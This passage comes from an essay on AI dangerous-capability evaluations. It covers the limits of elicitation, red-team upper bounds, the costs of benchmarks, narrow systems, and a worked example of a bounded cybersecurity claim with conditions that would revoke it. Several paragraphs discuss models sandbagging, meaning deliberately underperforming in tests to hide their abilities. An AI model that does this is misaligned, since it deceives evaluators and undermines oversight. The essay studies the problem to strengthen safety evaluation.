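Barnett and Thiergart of MIRI argue that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance, and more of the same testing won't provide one. A safety buffer doesn't solve this, because it works only if milder abilities appear early enough to leave time to react. A new elicitation method could unlock mild and dangerous abilities at the same time.

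They make a partial exception for human misuse. An evaluator of that risk needs to find only the abilities that attackers could find, and can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. A model that pursues its own aims is a harder case because it might use abilities that no evaluator discovered, or deliberately do badly in tests (*sandbagging*).

*When does capability elicitation bound risk* defends a limited kind of upper bound, in which a red team stands in for the attackers and is at least as capable as they are. A hundred full-time contractors, for instance, probably outnumber and outskill all the lone terrorists who might use a model. No red team can match the whole research community over several years, so the developer treats deployment as a series of short, fixed periods and tests again as methods improve. This requires keeping the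 model's parameters secure, because a developer can't withdraw a stolen copy.

The same essay gives some reasons to doubt that a model could sandbag unnoticed. Poor results on only a few tasks would look odd beside its other scores, and ordinary training would probably correct poor results on many. These reasons are weaker for skills where nobody knows what score to expect. Even without sandbagging, fine-tuning on human examples can also fail when the model's best method isn't a human one. On one set of research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did.

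Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that evaluators who outperform attackers can assess misuse, and the essay accepts that elicitation can fail, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. The reply is convincing when the attackers are amateurs who reach a model through its developer's service. It is much weaker when the attacker is a government with secret data, when anyone can download the model's parameters, or when the model might be hiding what it can do.

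Even the favourable case needs tasks that the model fails, and these are getting expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, written by a METR researcher in a personal capacity, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests Anthropic had used to rule out one level of research ability, so the company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said that the model couldn't fully replace a junior remote colleague. They may well have been right, but this was the opinion of people employed by the company selling the model.

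METR has since broadened its work, and *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

### Building systems with limited abilities

A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by building a system that is very good in one field and too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, which is valuable to biologists, but it cannot break into a server. A narrow system's effects are also easier to predict and interrupt. If such systems could deliver much of what people hope to get from more general ones, companies would have less reason to take the larger risk.

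In some fields, however, the useful ability is also the dangerous one. A system good at designing drugs may also be good at designing poisons. Tools can let a narrow model do more, so the developer has to judge the whole system. The filtering experiments also showed that narrow training data don't guarantee narrow abilities. Companies that take this approach have to give up the generality they are selling. The approach works best in fields that engineers understand well enough to say what the worst output could do, and much of the work people most want AI to do is outside those fields.

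### Rewriting "this model cannot do X"

Suppose a developer wants to claim, "This model cannot help an amateur attack critical infrastructure." The claim implies an upper limit that no test can support. It also omits how the amateur gets access and how hard anyone tried to make the model succeed.

The developer can use the template's example, in which apprentices score 40 percent. Twenty testers spend eight weeks on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. They give it hacking tools, fine-tune it on worked solutions, and allow 50 million tokens per attempt. They count a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, whether the model works alone or with a non-expert. The best setup solves 12 of 120 challenges, or 10 percent.

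The margin has two parts. If the challenges are a random sample of the relevant kind, chance alone could hide a true rate of up to about 17 percent. The developer adds another 15 points for better methods, nearly twice what METR gained in 2024, and gets 32 percent. That is below 40, so the developer can write:

> Until June 1, 2027, a person without security training who uses this model through our service is unlikely to match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting software flaws. In tests that ended on December 1, 2026, the model solved 10 percent of 120 challenges with our best setup, and apprentices solved 40 percent. We allow 7 percentage points for chance and 15 for better methods. We will withdraw this claim early if any of the events listed below occurs.

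The full statement would include the testers' methods and budgets, so that someone else could repeat the work. It still isn't a worst-case bound. An improvement as large as Naptime's would add 66 points and go straight past the margin, and nobody can rule one out. The developer therefore has to watch for it, along with other events that would void the claim:

- Someone steals or publishes the model's parameters.
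- The developer trains the model further, gives it a new tool, or lets users spend more tokens than the testers did.
- A new method adds more than 15 points to the score of this model or a similar one.
- A user without security training achieves something with the model that the testers couldn't.
- Investigators find that the model held back during the tests, or that apprentices are a poor guide to what a real attack requires.

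The developer should decide beforehand what it will do if one of these happens, for example suspending agent access until it has repeated the tests. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside auditors monitor the evidence and revoke approval as soon as the case fails. Goemans and colleagues give a good reason not to leave this to the developer, which is that it has a strong incentive to keep its product on the market.
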